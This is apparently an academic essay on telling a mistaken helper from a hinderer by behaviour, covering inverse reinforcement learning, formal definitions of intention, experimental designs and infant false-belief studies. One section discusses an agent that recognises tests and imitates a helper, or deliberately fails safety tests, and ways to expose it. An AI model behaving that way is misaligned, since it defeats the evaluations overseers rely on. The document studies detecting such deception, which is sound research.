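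The third experiment tested whether an earlier encounter changes how people divide the blame. The same red and blue figures met twice in the same place, and red always failed the second time. When blue was a helper, red succeeded the first time, then took a different route and missed out on the same help. When blue was a hinderer, it blocked red the same way both times. Half of the 100 participants saw both meetings, and half saw only the second.

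People who had seen the first meeting held red much more responsible for the second failure (72.7 out of 100, against 44.0) and blue somewhat less (49.9 against 59.5). They seem to have thought red should have learned from the first meeting what blue was like. Wu and colleagues modelled this by simulating what would have happened if red had drawn the right conclusion, and these simulations predicted the blame on red fairly well (0.79).

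But people who saw blue hinder red twice were more divided about blue's intentions than people who saw it happen once, which Wu and colleagues found puzzling. As at the roadside, seeing the same act again is weak evidence of motive if every explanation of the first act also predicts the second.

A sincere helper can look indifferent, too, if it doesn't yet know what the recipient wants. In *Help me help you* (Kumar and Steyvers, 2023), 80 pairs of people played a game with coloured blocks. One player had a secret goal, such as moving all the blue blocks into one room, and the other, the helper, could move a block or pass. Helpers passed on more than 40 per cent of their first turns and less often later, which suggests they were waiting for more evidence about the goal. An observer who assumed the helpers already knew the goal might have concluded that they didn't care about it.

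### The same behaviour with the opposite motive

All of these models assume that the agent's plans make sense given what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without that assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function *R*, which represents what it wants, and a *planner* *f*, which turns *R* into behaviour. The planner includes the agent's good reasoning, biases and false beliefs. An observer who knows how the agent behaves in every situation knows only the result, *f*(*R*).

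Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. The proof takes one line, because we can always choose a planner that produces that behaviour whatever reward function it is given. The man at the roadside might want the traveller to get home, want her to get lost, or want something unrelated, such as a goat. For each of these motives, some way of planning, however foolish, would lead him to divert her.

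Scientists face this sort of problem all the time, and they usually deal with it by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They show that three absurd explanations of any behaviour are close to the simplest possible:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner ignores rewards and just produces the behaviour.
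- The agent wants to do exactly what it does, and always takes the largest immediate reward.
- The agent hates doing exactly what it does, and always takes the smallest immediate reward.

They argue, though they can't prove it, that any explanation people would find reasonable is much more complex. It would have to specify people's biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

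One could object that each absurd explanation contains a full description of the behaviour, and the shortest way to describe someone's behaviour may be to say what they want and how they plan. In that case, the true explanation need not be longer than the absurd ones. This is a reasonable reply to those three, but it doesn't deal with another of their results, which matters more for judging motives. Take any explanation (*f*, *R*), and reverse both parts. The new agent wants the opposite of what *R* describes, and its planner makes the opposite choice for any given goal. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is the same. Either the man wants the traveller to get home and does what he thinks best for that, or he wants her not to get home and does what he thinks worst for that. "Pick the highest score" and "pick the lowest score" are about equally long instructions, so simplicity can't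 decide between them. (The result depends on the programming language. Somebody could design one that made the true explanation very short, but only by knowing it already.)

In the roadside example, a helper and a hinderer can act alike even when neither reasons strangely. Most observers would ignore the possibility that a man always does what he thinks will defeat his own purpose, but the example doesn't depend on such a man. A helper who gives the bridge 0.3 expects the diversion to leave the traveller 3 better off. A hinderer who gives it 0.9 expects the diversion to leave her 3 worse off. If the helper cares as much about her gain as the hinderer does about her loss, they will go to the same trouble to stop her. In general, a helper with a belief of *p* matches a hinderer with a belief of 1.2 − *p*, as long as both values are from 0 to 1.

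*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that when two theories make identical predictions, no data can change their relative probability. This hardly matters in physics, where either theory will do for making predictions. Similarly, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that someone who only wants to imitate an agent doesn't need to know its true intentions. But the traveller may want to know whether to trust the man with something else, where the helper and the hinderer would behave differently. An AI that misreads a person's motive can do great damage when it tries to serve them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, if every reward function remains possible, whatever the AI does could turn out to be at least half as bad as the worst mistake available.

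Behaviour can also fail to reveal a person's beliefs, even when the observer knows the goal. Reddy and colleagues encountered this problem when they estimated how people think a game's controls work. If a person has only ever done one task, such as walking to a target, then the belief that every action leads straight to the target would explain any behaviour perfectly. Walking in circles would be as sensible as walking towards the target to someone who believed that.

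Somebody who has already decided that the man at the roadside means well can explain any harm he does by supposing that he thought it was the quickest way to get her home. That explanation fits the facts no worse than any other, but it would fit whatever he did, so it is no evidence that he means well.

### What an observer has to add

Watching an agent in many situations can help a great deal if a helper and a hinderer would act differently in some of them. Suppose the ferry breaks down and is now so slow that it is worth only 0.5 to the traveller, and the man knows this. A hinderer who diverted her before thinks the bridge is worth more than 6, so he will divert her again. A helper who gives the bridge a 0.1 chance thinks it is worth 1, so he lets her try it. Letting her go therefore shows that he is a helper, while diverting her means he is either a hinderer or a helper who gives the bridge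 less than a 0.05 chance. Suppose that after the first diversion the observer thought the man was equally likely to be a helper or a hinderer, and that a helper's estimate of the bridge's chance was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.6. After the second diversion, the chance that he is a helper is only 1 in 13.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) starts from the fact that behaviour in one environment can't identify an agent's exact reward function. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that two sets of behaviour can identify it, except for a constant added to every reward, if the same rewards lie behind both and the effects of actions differ enough between the two. The constant makes no difference to what the agent wants.

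But these results assume that the agent plans well and that the observer knows what the agent expects its actions to do. Neither assumption is safe when the agent may be mistaken. The man's belief about this bridge may be no guide to his belief about the next one, and if the observer allows that he may have a new false belief at every crossing, watching more crossings doesn't help. Varying the situations doesn't rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed planner either, because that planner reverses every choice in every situation. Observing the man in many situations therefore restores most of what an observer needs if his beliefs are stable and his reasoning is roughly sound, and very little otherwise.

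An observer can also learn what the man believes by watching him do something whose goal is obvious. Suppose he lives across the river. If he takes the slow ferry home every evening, he probably doubts the bridge, unless he enjoys boats. An observer who started from even odds and is now 95 per cent sure that he doubts the bridge will also be 95 per cent sure that he is a helper. If he sends everybody else to the ferry and then walks home over the bridge, he is probably a hinderer, or has some other reason for wanting people on the ferry.

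Researchers have used known goals in this way. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated how professional tennis players thought the direction of their serve affected their chances. This was possible because the study could safely assume that servers want to win the game, although it also had to restrict what form the beliefs could take. Reddy and colleagues' method also relies on known goals. In a test on simulated users, it did much better than a method that estimated beliefs and goals together, though that method still beat chance. The estimated beliefs became more accurate when there were more tasks with known goals. This approach seems to restore more than any of the others, but only for beliefs that carry over from tasks where the goal is known to the one where it is in doubt.

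People rely too much on sacrifices as evidence of motive. If the man gives up a lot to divert the traveller, he must give her utility a large weight, but that weight could be positive or negative. To tell which, the observer has to assume a limit on its size. Suppose nobody gives another person's utility more weight than their own, in either direction. The traveller can gain at most 6 from the diversion, if the bridge is certainly down, and lose at most 4, if it is certainly standing. So a man who gives up 5 to stop her can't be a hinderer. But if the ferry were worth 4 instead of 6, she could gain at most 4 and lose at most 6, and the same sacrifice would show that he was a hinderer.

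People may read too much into effort even when beliefs aren't in question. In one of Ullman and colleagues' scenarios, the small figure is nearly at its goal when the large one pushes it one step closer, then leaves for the tree. Participants took the push as strong evidence of helping. Under the model, it was not strong evidence, because the small figure hardly needed the push and a helper could have skipped it. The participants may have been right, since people make small unnecessary gestures out of kindness, but someone pretending to be kind would make them too.

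The remaining way to narrow down the motive is to start with better information about what the agent is likely to believe and want. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think that the can contains tuna. If we already know that he hates anchovies, a mistake is the more likely explanation. For the man at the roadside, it would help to know whether he could see the river from his chair and who he had spoken to that morning. An observer who goes from having no idea what he believes to being 80 per cent sure also goes from 50 to 80 per cent sure of his motive. If the information is wrong, the conclusion about his motive will be wrong to the same degree.

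The strongest assumption in common use is *rational expectations*, the economists' term for beliefs that match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust explain that it lets researchers estimate beliefs directly from what happens in the world. It may be reasonable for experienced people making familiar decisions, but here it would rule out well-meaning people who are wrong. If the bridge is very likely to be standing, we would have to conclude that a man who diverts the traveller is a hinderer, even if he actually believes the bridge is down.

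A weaker assumption is that people believe roughly what they ought to, given what they have seen. The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommends a similar approach to predicting behaviour, in which we treat an agent as rational and work out what it ought to believe and want. *preferences as an instinctive stance* contrasts this with attributing preferences to people in order to satisfy them, which requires getting the preferences right as well as the predictions.

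People constantly judge each other's motives and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that they did not get these assumptions from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*, and hope that a few simple ones will be enough for a machine to infer the rest. One is presumably that people don't systematically defeat their own purposes. Another might be that a stranger who stops someone on the road is more likely to be misinformed than malicious, although observers with different experience may assume otherwise.

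## Which experiments could separate a mistaken helper from a hinderer?

A helper who doubts the bridge is safe and a hinderer who trusts it would both divert travellers, so watching the man do this repeatedly can't show which he is. An experimenter can change what the man believes, or what his choices lead to, and see whether he acts differently. Two formal definitions of intention suggest which changes to make, because both depend on what an agent would do if its circumstances were different.

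### Settling the outcome in advance

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob would have no reason to light the fire if the money were going to arrive anyway, but he would still light it if something else were going to wreck Alice's car. So he intends to get the money, and the loss of the car is a side effect.

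Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, had already made this idea precise. They describe an agent by its *epistemic state*, which combines its utilities with its probabilities for how the world works and what state it is in. Suppose the agent does *a*, and O is a variable such as whether the money arrives. The agent intends to affect O if there is a set of variables O′, containing O, and an alternative act *a*′ such that

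EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a*′, with O′ fixed at the values *a* would have given it)

and no smaller part of O′ would be enough to make this true. EU is expected utility by the agent's own beliefs.

The requirement that O′ be as small as possible excludes side effects such as the car. The definition allows several variables in O′ because an agent can have several reasons. In one example, Louis plants a bomb because he wants two people at a lunch table dead. If one of them were certain to die anyway, he would still plant it to kill the other, so we have to make both deaths certain to remove his reason to act.

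To intend to *bring about* a particular value of O, the agent must intend to affect O, think that *a* might produce that value, and expect no other value that *a* might produce to be better.

In the roadside case, let J be what the journey is worth to the traveller, and suppose the helper's utility is J and the hinderer's is −J. For the helper, diverting her is worth 6 and letting her go is worth 1. If J were going to be 6 whatever he did, letting her go would also be worth 6, so he intends to affect J. For the hinderer, diverting her is worth −6 and letting her go is worth −9. If J were going to be 6 whatever he did, letting her go would also be worth −6, so he too intends to affect J. Since a diversion can only make J equal to 6, both intend to bring about a journey worth 6.

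The definition is right about this, because both men want her on the ferry. The helper expects 6 to be better for her than the alternative, and the hinderer expects it to be worse. But a man who earns a commission from the ferry company for each passenger would still divert her if J were fixed, so he doesn't intend to affect J. Fixing J therefore separates people who want her journey to go well or badly from people who don't care how it goes.

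### Settling it in only some circumstances

Ward and colleagues add a refinement that does separate the helper from the hinderer. It was meant to fix a problem with outcomes that an agent would like but can't influence. In their example, an algorithm recommends videos and gets its highest reward when a user falls asleep with the app running. By the earlier definition, the algorithm intends the user to "watch" only in this case, because it is the best outcome, even though the algorithm can't make anyone fall asleep.

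Their solution is to ask in which *settings* the agent intends an outcome. A setting is one way that everything outside the agent's control might turn out. An agent with policy π intentionally causes the outcome of O in a setting *e* if there is a set of variables Y containing O, a set of settings for each variable (including *e* for O), and an alternative policy π̂ such that

EU(π) ≤ EU(π̂, with each variable in Y fixed as it would be under π, but only in its chosen settings)

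and no smaller choice of variables or settings would be enough.

The roadside example has two settings, bridge standing and bridge down. Diverting the traveller is worth 6 to the helper and −6 to the hinderer. The table shows what each man believes letting her go would be worth to him if something else fixed J at 6 in some of the settings.

| J is fixed at 6 | Helper (gives the bridge 0.1) | Hinderer (gives the bridge 0.9) |
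|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | −9 |
| Only if the bridge is standing | 0.6 | −5.4 |
| Only if the bridge is down | 6.4 | −9.6 |
| Always | 6 | −6 |

Fixing J in the setting where the bridge is down removes the helper's reason to divert her, while fixing J in the setting where it is standing removes the hinderer's. So if the bridge is actually standing, the hinderer intentionally caused her slower journey and the helper did not, even though both diverted her with the same result.

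Both definitions use the agent's own probabilities. Both papers illustrate this with a man who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him and is so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. The man wanted his uncle dead, but he didn't believe the pedestrian was his uncle, so he didn't intend to kill him by running him over. To judge blame, however, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probabilities the agent should have had, as when a doctor harms a patient because he was too lazy to read a drug's warnings.

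An experimenter can't observe an agent's probabilities directly, so Ward and colleagues supplement their definition of intention based on expected utilities with a behavioural one. Under the behavioural definition, an agent intended an outcome if it changes its policy when somebody guarantees that outcome. They prove that the two definitions agree for an agent that would act optimally under every possible intervention and changes its policy only for a strict gain. A helper with a false belief about the bridge doesn't act optimally in the real world, so the proof applies to him only if the experimenter models the world as he believes it to be.

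### What each kind of agent would do

Fixing the outcome in only one setting is sometimes practical. Suppose the experimenter stations the boatman from the earlier example at the bridge, so that the bridge route is worth 8 to the traveller even if the bridge is down. If the man thinks the bridge is standing with probability *p*, he should value letting her go at 10*p* + 8(1 − *p*), or 8 + 2*p*. This is more than the ferry's 6 whatever *p* is, so a helper will let her go and a hinderer will still divert her, and the experimenter doesn't have to know what either of them believes about the bridge. The test works only if the man believes the boatman is there and has no danger in mind other than a fallen bridge. A helper who thinks there are robbers on the bridge road would still send her to the ferry.

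The next table lists predictions for four men in this test and several others. All four begin by diverting the traveller. The helper gives the bridge a 0.1 probability of being safe and weights her utility at 1, while the hinderer gives it 0.9 and weights her utility at −1. The indifferent man diverts her for a fee from the ferry company. The fourth man doubts the bridge and cares about her journey only because her family pays him more if it goes better.

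| Change | Helper | Hinderer | Indifferent | Helps only for reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He sees that the bridge is standing | Lets her go | Diverts her | Diverts her | Lets her go |
| He sees that the bridge is down | Diverts her | Lets her go | Diverts her | Diverts her |
| He learns that she wants to paint the ruins of a bridge | Lets her go | Lets her go | Diverts her | Lets her go |
| Her journey will be worth 6 whatever he does | Lets her go | Lets her go | Diverts her | Lets her go |
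| A boatman waits at the bridge | Lets her go | Diverts her | Diverts her | Lets her go |
| She can check the bridge at no cost | Welcomes it | Discourages it | Discourages it | Welcomes it |
| Diverting her takes more effort | Stops when it costs more than 5 | Stops when it costs more than 3 | Stops when it costs more than the fee | Stops when it costs more than he expects to earn |
| All payments end | Diverts her | Diverts her | Lets her go | Lets her go |

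(The fourth row assumes that stopping her takes at least a little effort. Otherwise, men with nothing to gain might do it anyway.)

Letting the traveller check the bridge herself, and seeing whether the man tries to stop her, is more revealing than letting him speak. A mistaken helper and a lying hinderer would both tell her that the bridge is down. By the earlier calculation, checking gives her an expected 6 + 4*p*, which is never less than the 6 she gets from the ferry, so a helper has no reason to stop her, whatever he believes about the bridge. The main exception is a helper who thinks she would misread what she saw. A hinderer does have a reason to stop her, unless he is sure that the bridge is down.

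Making the man give up more in order to act shows how strongly he cares, but not whether he wants to help or hinder her. If he is paid to help, ending the payments shows whether he helps only for the reward. A man who does will otherwise behave exactly like any other helper. This test shouldn't count against him, since he is trying to help her while the payments last.

### Changing a belief and a goal together

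The experimenter can often change the man's belief without deceiving him, by taking him to look at the bridge. If it is standing, a helper will stop diverting people and a hinderer won't. If it is down, a helper will keep diverting them, and a hinderer who had thought it was sound will start waving them through. The experimenter still can't be sure the man believed what he saw. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a helper would look at a sound bridge and still think it would collapse. If the man was equally likely to be a helper or a hinderer beforehand, and he keeps diverting people after seeing the bridge standing, the chance that he is a helper falls to about 5 per cent.

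An experimenter can even supply the probabilities. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies an experimenter who can choose what every action leads to. The agent's choices between pairs of states reveal which states it likes most and least. The experimenter then has the agent choose between each remaining state and a gamble over those two, and adjusts the odds until the agent switches. The number of experiments grows only logarithmically with the number of states and the desired precision.

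An experiment could give the man at the roadside two levers. One puts the traveller on the ferry, and the other gets her home fast with probability *q* and otherwise leaves her stranded. A helper pulls the second lever when *q* is above 0.6, and a hinderer pulls it when *q* is below 0.6. As long as he believes the stated odds, his opinion of the bridge doesn't affect which lever he pulls.

But changing his belief about the bridge can't show that he is trying to help her. Suppose he is a warden who only cares about keeping people off broken bridges. He will divert her when he thinks the bridge is down and let her cross when he thinks it is standing, just as a helper would. To tell a warden from a helper, the experimenter has to change what the man believes she wants.

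Suppose he learns that she is a painter looking for a ruined bridge, and that if there isn't one she would rather spend the day on the ferry. For her, a fallen bridge is worth 10 and a standing one 0. This change alone doesn't separate the helper from the hinderer either, because both let her go. The helper thinks the bridge is down and wants her to be able to paint it, while the hinderer thinks it is standing and wants her to be disappointed.

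The two changes are strongest in combination. With two beliefs and two goals there are four situations, and this is what a helper does in each:

| | She wants to get home | She wants to paint the ruins |
|---|---|---|
| He believes the bridge is standing | Lets her go | Diverts her |
| He believes the bridge is down | Diverts her | Lets her go |

A hinderer does the opposite in all four. The warden diverts her whenever he believes the bridge is down, the ferry company's man always diverts her, and someone who simply does as he is asked never does. A man who decided by tossing a coin would match the helper's pattern one time in sixteen. To match it reliably, an agent has to combine what it believes about the bridge with what it believes about her. That is close to the minimal definition of trying to help, which requires an agent to act because it believes the act will serve the recipient's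 goal. None of the other tests, alone or in pairs, checks both parts so directly. (Psychologists have used parts of this design with children and animals.)

The result still depends on the assumption that the man does what he thinks will achieve his goal. If he wanted her to fail but always did what he thought would defeat that goal, he would produce the helper's pattern in all four situations.

### An agent that recognises the test

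A hinderer who realises that someone is testing him can do whatever a helper would do. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason why watching behaviour may not be enough, because a system with bad goals may behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, when that is useful to it.

A hinderer can act like a helper if he wants to look helpful, as the blue figure did in the animations by Wu and colleagues. Suppose the experimenter has shown the man that the bridge is standing, and that diverting the traveller would lower her utility by 4. A hinderer who weights her utility at −1 would gain 4 by diverting her, but he will let her go if he expects to lose more than that by being exposed.

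How strongly a pass suggests that the man is a helper therefore depends on how likely a hinderer is to recognise the test. Suppose the man is equally likely to be a helper or a hinderer, a helper always passes, and a hinderer passes only if he recognises the test, which he does with probability *r*. After one pass, the chance that the man is a helper is 1/(1 + *r*), which is 91 per cent if *r* is 0.1 but only 53 per cent if *r* is 0.9. If a hinderer has an independent 0.9 chance of recognising each test, ten passes raise the chance that the man is a helper to 74 per cent. But if a hinderer has recognised the experimenter, and so knows about every test, ten passes are no stronger evidence than one.

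Failing a test is still evidence that someone is a hinderer, since a helper has little reason to fail on purpose. The experimenter can also make imitation harder, for example by hiding the tests among ordinary encounters, so that a hinderer has to behave well all the time or risk exposure. This protects travellers, but it doesn't reveal the motive of a hinderer who always behaves well.

A better way is to test the agent when the experimenter secretly knows what he believes. A hinderer who diverts people from a bridge usually claims he thought it was down. If somebody secretly saw him walk across it that morning, the experimenter knows he believes it is standing, but he may still feel safe diverting people. To imitate a helper, he must know what a helper with his beliefs would do and which beliefs the experimenter thinks he has, and he can easily be wrong about the second.

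Raising the stakes also makes the two easier to tell apart, because a hinderer then gives up more by pretending to help. But it is hard to justify putting a real traveller in danger to test someone's motives, and a staged danger is easier to recognise as a test. Staging may also make a helper look like a hinderer, since a well-meaning man who guesses that the traveller is an actor has less reason to take care.

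### Beliefs and goals that are hard to isolate

The table assumes that an experimenter can change one belief and leave everything else in place. This is simple in a computer model. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a program that predicts where people are going, with separate inputs for their beliefs and their desires. When the researchers changed the belief inputs but not the desires, making a person's destination appear closed and similar places open, the program reliably gave that destination a lower probability. But they were editing an observer's model of a person, and a real person has no separate belief inputs to edit.

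Ward and colleagues found this problem when they tested their behavioural definition on GPT-4. They asked it to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, because it changed its behaviour once that outcome was settled.

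They offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the extra sentence named C-4, in which case the sentence changed a different belief from the one they intended. Or GPT-4 may have recognised their purpose from the start, and the sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Similarly, telling the man at the roadside that the bridge is sound might also lead him to think that the traveller has friends nearby, or that someone is checking up on him.

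Experimenters can deal with some of this by changing the same belief in several ways. The man could see the bridge, hear about it from a neighbour, or meet someone who has just crossed it. Each method has its own side effects, so if he responds the same way to all three methods, the side effects are less likely to explain his response. A control condition also helps, such as having the same neighbour tell him something irrelevant.

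A more basic objection is that some agents may have no stable beliefs or goals to find. Arghal and colleagues tested a model that had to walk to a goal square in a simple maze. When they added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. Someone who saw only those moves might think it wanted the key. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively from an agent's behaviour or internal states.

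The tests can still be useful when an agent's goals aren't perfectly stable, because the tests can produce a score instead of a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores an agent by how much better we can predict its choices if we assume that it is pursuing a given goal, at whatever level of competence fits best, than if we assume that it chooses at random. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right to find cheese. If it always goes towards the cheese, it scores ln 2, or about 0.69. If it does so 80 per cent of the time, it scores 0.19, and if it chooses at random, it scores 0.

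A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from where the cheese is. So a perfect helper and a perfect hinderer would get the same score for the traveller's utility. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the score could be made negative for an agent that does worse than chance, and that adjustment is needed here.

The score should also use what the agent believes. Suppose a helper is wrong about the bridge every day, so he diverts the traveller when it is standing and lets her go when it is down. His adjusted score would be −0.69 if measured against the bridge's real state, the same as for a hinderer who is always right, but +0.69 if measured against the state he believes it is in.

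Incompetence can also lower the score. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) accounts for this by first measuring a model's abilities and then measuring how fully the model uses them on its assigned task. Most of the models it tested were not fully goal-directed even by this standard. If an agent's score stays near zero on tests well within its abilities, it is probably neither trying to help nor trying to hinder.

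### Outside the tested range

A motive that explains an agent's behavior in every test may still not explain what it does elsewhere. Ward and colleagues discuss a program trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program appeared to be trying to get it. When researchers moved the coin, the program ran past it to the end of the level. A program trained with the coin in many different places did go after the coin.

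Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that some of this uncertainty is unavoidable, even if the agent does what it thinks best and has correct beliefs about the effects of its decisions in the situation where we observed it. In one example, a medical AI knows exactly how well each of two treatments works for ordinary patients. It must then treat patients whose blood pressure another drug holds fixed. Two causal models fit everything the AI has seen, but a different treatment is best under each. Since we can't tell which model the AI has, we can't predict which treatment it will choose.

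Observing the agent in more situations narrows the possibilities. But if the agent knows only that something has changed, and nobody has specified how, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any decision.

Bellot and colleagues also show that an agent's behaviour can put limits on how much harm it believes it is doing, but can't reveal the exact amount. Suppose 60 per cent of patients recover with a drug and 50 per cent recover without it. A doctor who knows this could believe that the drug harms nobody and saves one patient in ten. She could also believe that it saves half of patients and harms 40 per cent who would have recovered anyway. The drug is worth prescribing on average under either belief, so we can't tell which she holds by watching her prescribe it.

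Experimenters should therefore specify which situations their conclusions about motive cover. If the man passes the tests at several crossings, with various travellers and in different weather, it is reasonable to trust him at the next crossing, but there is much less reason to trust him with the traveller's savings.

### Evidence from inside the agent

Some of these problems would be easier to solve if an experimenter could read an agent's beliefs directly. Knowing what the man believed about the bridge when he diverted the traveller would settle whether he was a mistaken helper or a hinderer, the two main possibilities, without changing anything in the situation.

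Researchers can attempt such readings with artificial agents. Arghal and colleagues trained small programs, called probes, to infer from the language model's internal activity the positions it represented for itself and the goal square. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. Researchers can then ask whether a wrong move was sensible given where the model placed the goal, just as we would ask about a mistaken helper.

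An agent's behaviour alone may sometimes reveal its world-model. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a method for recovering an approximate world-model from the choices of an agent that can achieve a wide range of goals. The recovered model becomes more accurate as the agent gets closer to perfect performance and can handle longer sequences of goals. The accuracy guarantee is therefore weakest for an agent that often fails because its beliefs are false, which is the kind of helper we most need to understand.

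Internal evidence could also expose a hinderer posing as a helper, because it has to keep track of who is watching and what they will conclude, and act accordingly. If an experimenter could find the agent's internal representation of being tested and switch it off, a hinderer would have no reason to pretend, while a helper would go on as before. Similarly, changing the agent's internal estimate of the bridge would be a cleaner way to change its belief than telling it something, provided the experimenter had found the representation the agent actually uses.

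Even complete access to an agent's internals might not rule out the man who reasons backwards. One machine might score actions by how well the traveller would do and pick the highest score, while another scores them by how badly she would do and picks the lowest. The two machines differ only by a minus sign and would treat her identically, so it seems more reasonable to say that both are trying to help her than to call the second a self-defeating hinderer.

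## How has it been tested in children and animals?

Infants and animals can't tell us what they believed or what they were trying to do, so researchers have used simple belief interventions. Someone moves a toy or hides a treat, and the researchers control who sees it. They then check whether this changes how a child or animal helps, or whom it prefers after watching others help.

### Helping an adult who is mistaken

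*Eighteen-month-old infants show false belief understanding in an active helping paradigm* (Buttelmann, Carpenter and Tomasello, 2009) describes a test in which a man puts a toy caterpillar in one of two boxes. An assistant then moves the toy to the other box and locks both. The man is out of the room during the move in one condition and watches it in the other. He then tugs at the lid of the first box, which is now empty, fails to open it and looks puzzled. The child has learned how to unlock the boxes and can help him.

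The man does the same thing in both conditions, but the right way to help him is different. If he missed the move, he presumably wants the toy and thinks it is still in the first box, so the child should open the other one. If he saw the move, he must want the first box open for some other reason. The child is the helper here and the man is the recipient, so the test examines whether a helper can use the recipient's world-model to work out his goal. These are the numbers of children who opened the box with the toy in it:

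| Age | The man missed the move | The man saw the move |
|---|---|---|
| 30 months | 10 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| 18 months | 18 of 25 | 4 of 25 |
| 16 months | 20 of 25 | 11 of 25 |

A child who just wanted the caterpillar would go to the toy in both conditions, and a child who copied the man would go to the empty box in both. Neither explanation fits the two older groups. The 16-month-olds are harder to interpret, because they chose about evenly between the toy and the empty box when the man had seen the move. The results also describe only infants who were willing to help a stranger, since another 18 of the 18-month-olds and 26 of the 16-month-olds did not help at all.

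The conditions differed in more than the man's belief. Priewasser, Rafetseder and colleagues (2018), in *Helping as an early indicator of a theory of mind*, point out that when the man was away, the assistant moved the toy as a trick, giggling and hushing the child. This suggests that the toy was his and that he would want it back. In the other condition, he watched her move it and didn't complain, so he seemed to have lost interest in it. A child could use these signs to judge what he wanted without considering what he believed.

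This objection draws on a theory that Roessler and Perner (2015), in *Pro-social cognition*, apply to toddlers' helping. On this theory, young children explain actions by facts about the situation, not by anyone's view of it. If it starts to rain on a birthday cake, the cake needs shelter, which gives anyone nearby a reason to move it. Similarly, the child fetches the man's toy from the second box because the toy is there and it would be good for him to have it.

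To test the two readings against each other, Priewasser and colleagues added a third box that had never held the toy. The man missed the move as before, but then tugged at the third box, where he had no reason to think the toy was. They reasoned that a child who relied on his belief should help him open the third box, while a child who relied on the earlier signs of interest should fetch the toy. Of the 24 children who chose one of these two boxes, 18 opened the one with the toy and 6 the third box. Children also tended to pick whichever box was in the middle, but the result was similar without those choices.

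The philosopher Pierre Jacob asks in *Can teleology explain why very young children help a mistaken agent?* (Cognition and Culture) how a child could see that the man has gone to the wrong box without understanding that he has a false belief. Jacob also doubts that children who understand beliefs would have to open the third box. They might find the man's behaviour baffling, remember that he likes the toy and doesn't know where it is, and decide that the toy is the best thing to give him. Priewasser and colleagues replied in the comments that the man's choice is a mistake because the toy isn't there, whatever he thinks. They added that if children can work out from his earlier behaviour what he wants, the original test doesn't show that they considered his beliefs.

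This answer seems right about the original test. Jacob has shown that the third box doesn't prove children ignore beliefs, but the two-box test was supposed to show that children need to understand beliefs to pass it. Buttelmann had already replied to an earlier version of the objection in *Calling for Careful Designs for the Evaluation of Interactive Behavioral Measures* (2017), noting that 18-month-olds have passed related tests that involve no trick. So infants can pass such tests without the trick, but the trick and the man's apparent interest in the toy may still have influenced them in this one.

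Other laboratories have had mixed success in repeating the result. In Priewasser and colleagues' two-box version, 13 of 14 children fetched the toy when the adult had missed the move, but so did 8 of 14 when the adult had seen it. *Do infants understand false beliefs?* (Poulin-Dubois, Rakoczy and colleagues, 2018) describes several partial replications like this, where children respond differently in the two conditions but don't reliably choose the expected box in each. This pattern could mean that children track beliefs, or that they notice only whether the adult knows where the toy is and help by showing the adult if not. One team found no effect. Only 37 per cent of its infants passed when the adult had a false belief, and 58 per cent did after the researchers moved the boxes a little further away.

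Baillargeon, Buttelmann and Southgate (2018), in *Interpreting failed replications of early false-belief findings*, defend the original finding. They count more than 30 published reports of early false-belief understanding, using 11 methods, and attribute many of the failed replications to changes in procedure. For example, infants who sit too close to the boxes may grab one on impulse. Poulin-Dubois and colleagues, who consider the question open, reply that few infants in that study grabbed at both boxes, and that a result doesn't deserve more trust just because it came first.

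Results from a related task have held up less well. In *Actions do not speak louder than words*, Wenzel, Dörrenberg and colleagues (2020) describe a game in which a woman points to a box and asks for the object inside, unaware that somebody has swapped it for another. Two laboratories repeated this with 48 infants aged 17 months, and the study also tested older children and adults. Only the adults showed any sign of using her belief to decide which object she meant.

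None of these tests shows why the children help. Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello studied this in *Young Children Are Intrinsically Motivated to See Others Helped* (2012) by measuring two-year-olds' pupils, which widen with arousal. The children's pupils were wider when an adult didn't get something she needed than when she did, and it made little difference whether the child or someone else gave it to her. This resembles testing what an agent intends by settling the outcome in advance. If the children had mainly wanted credit or company, another person's help should not have satisfied them. They may still have simply liked seeing a task completed.

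### Apes that help and apes that point

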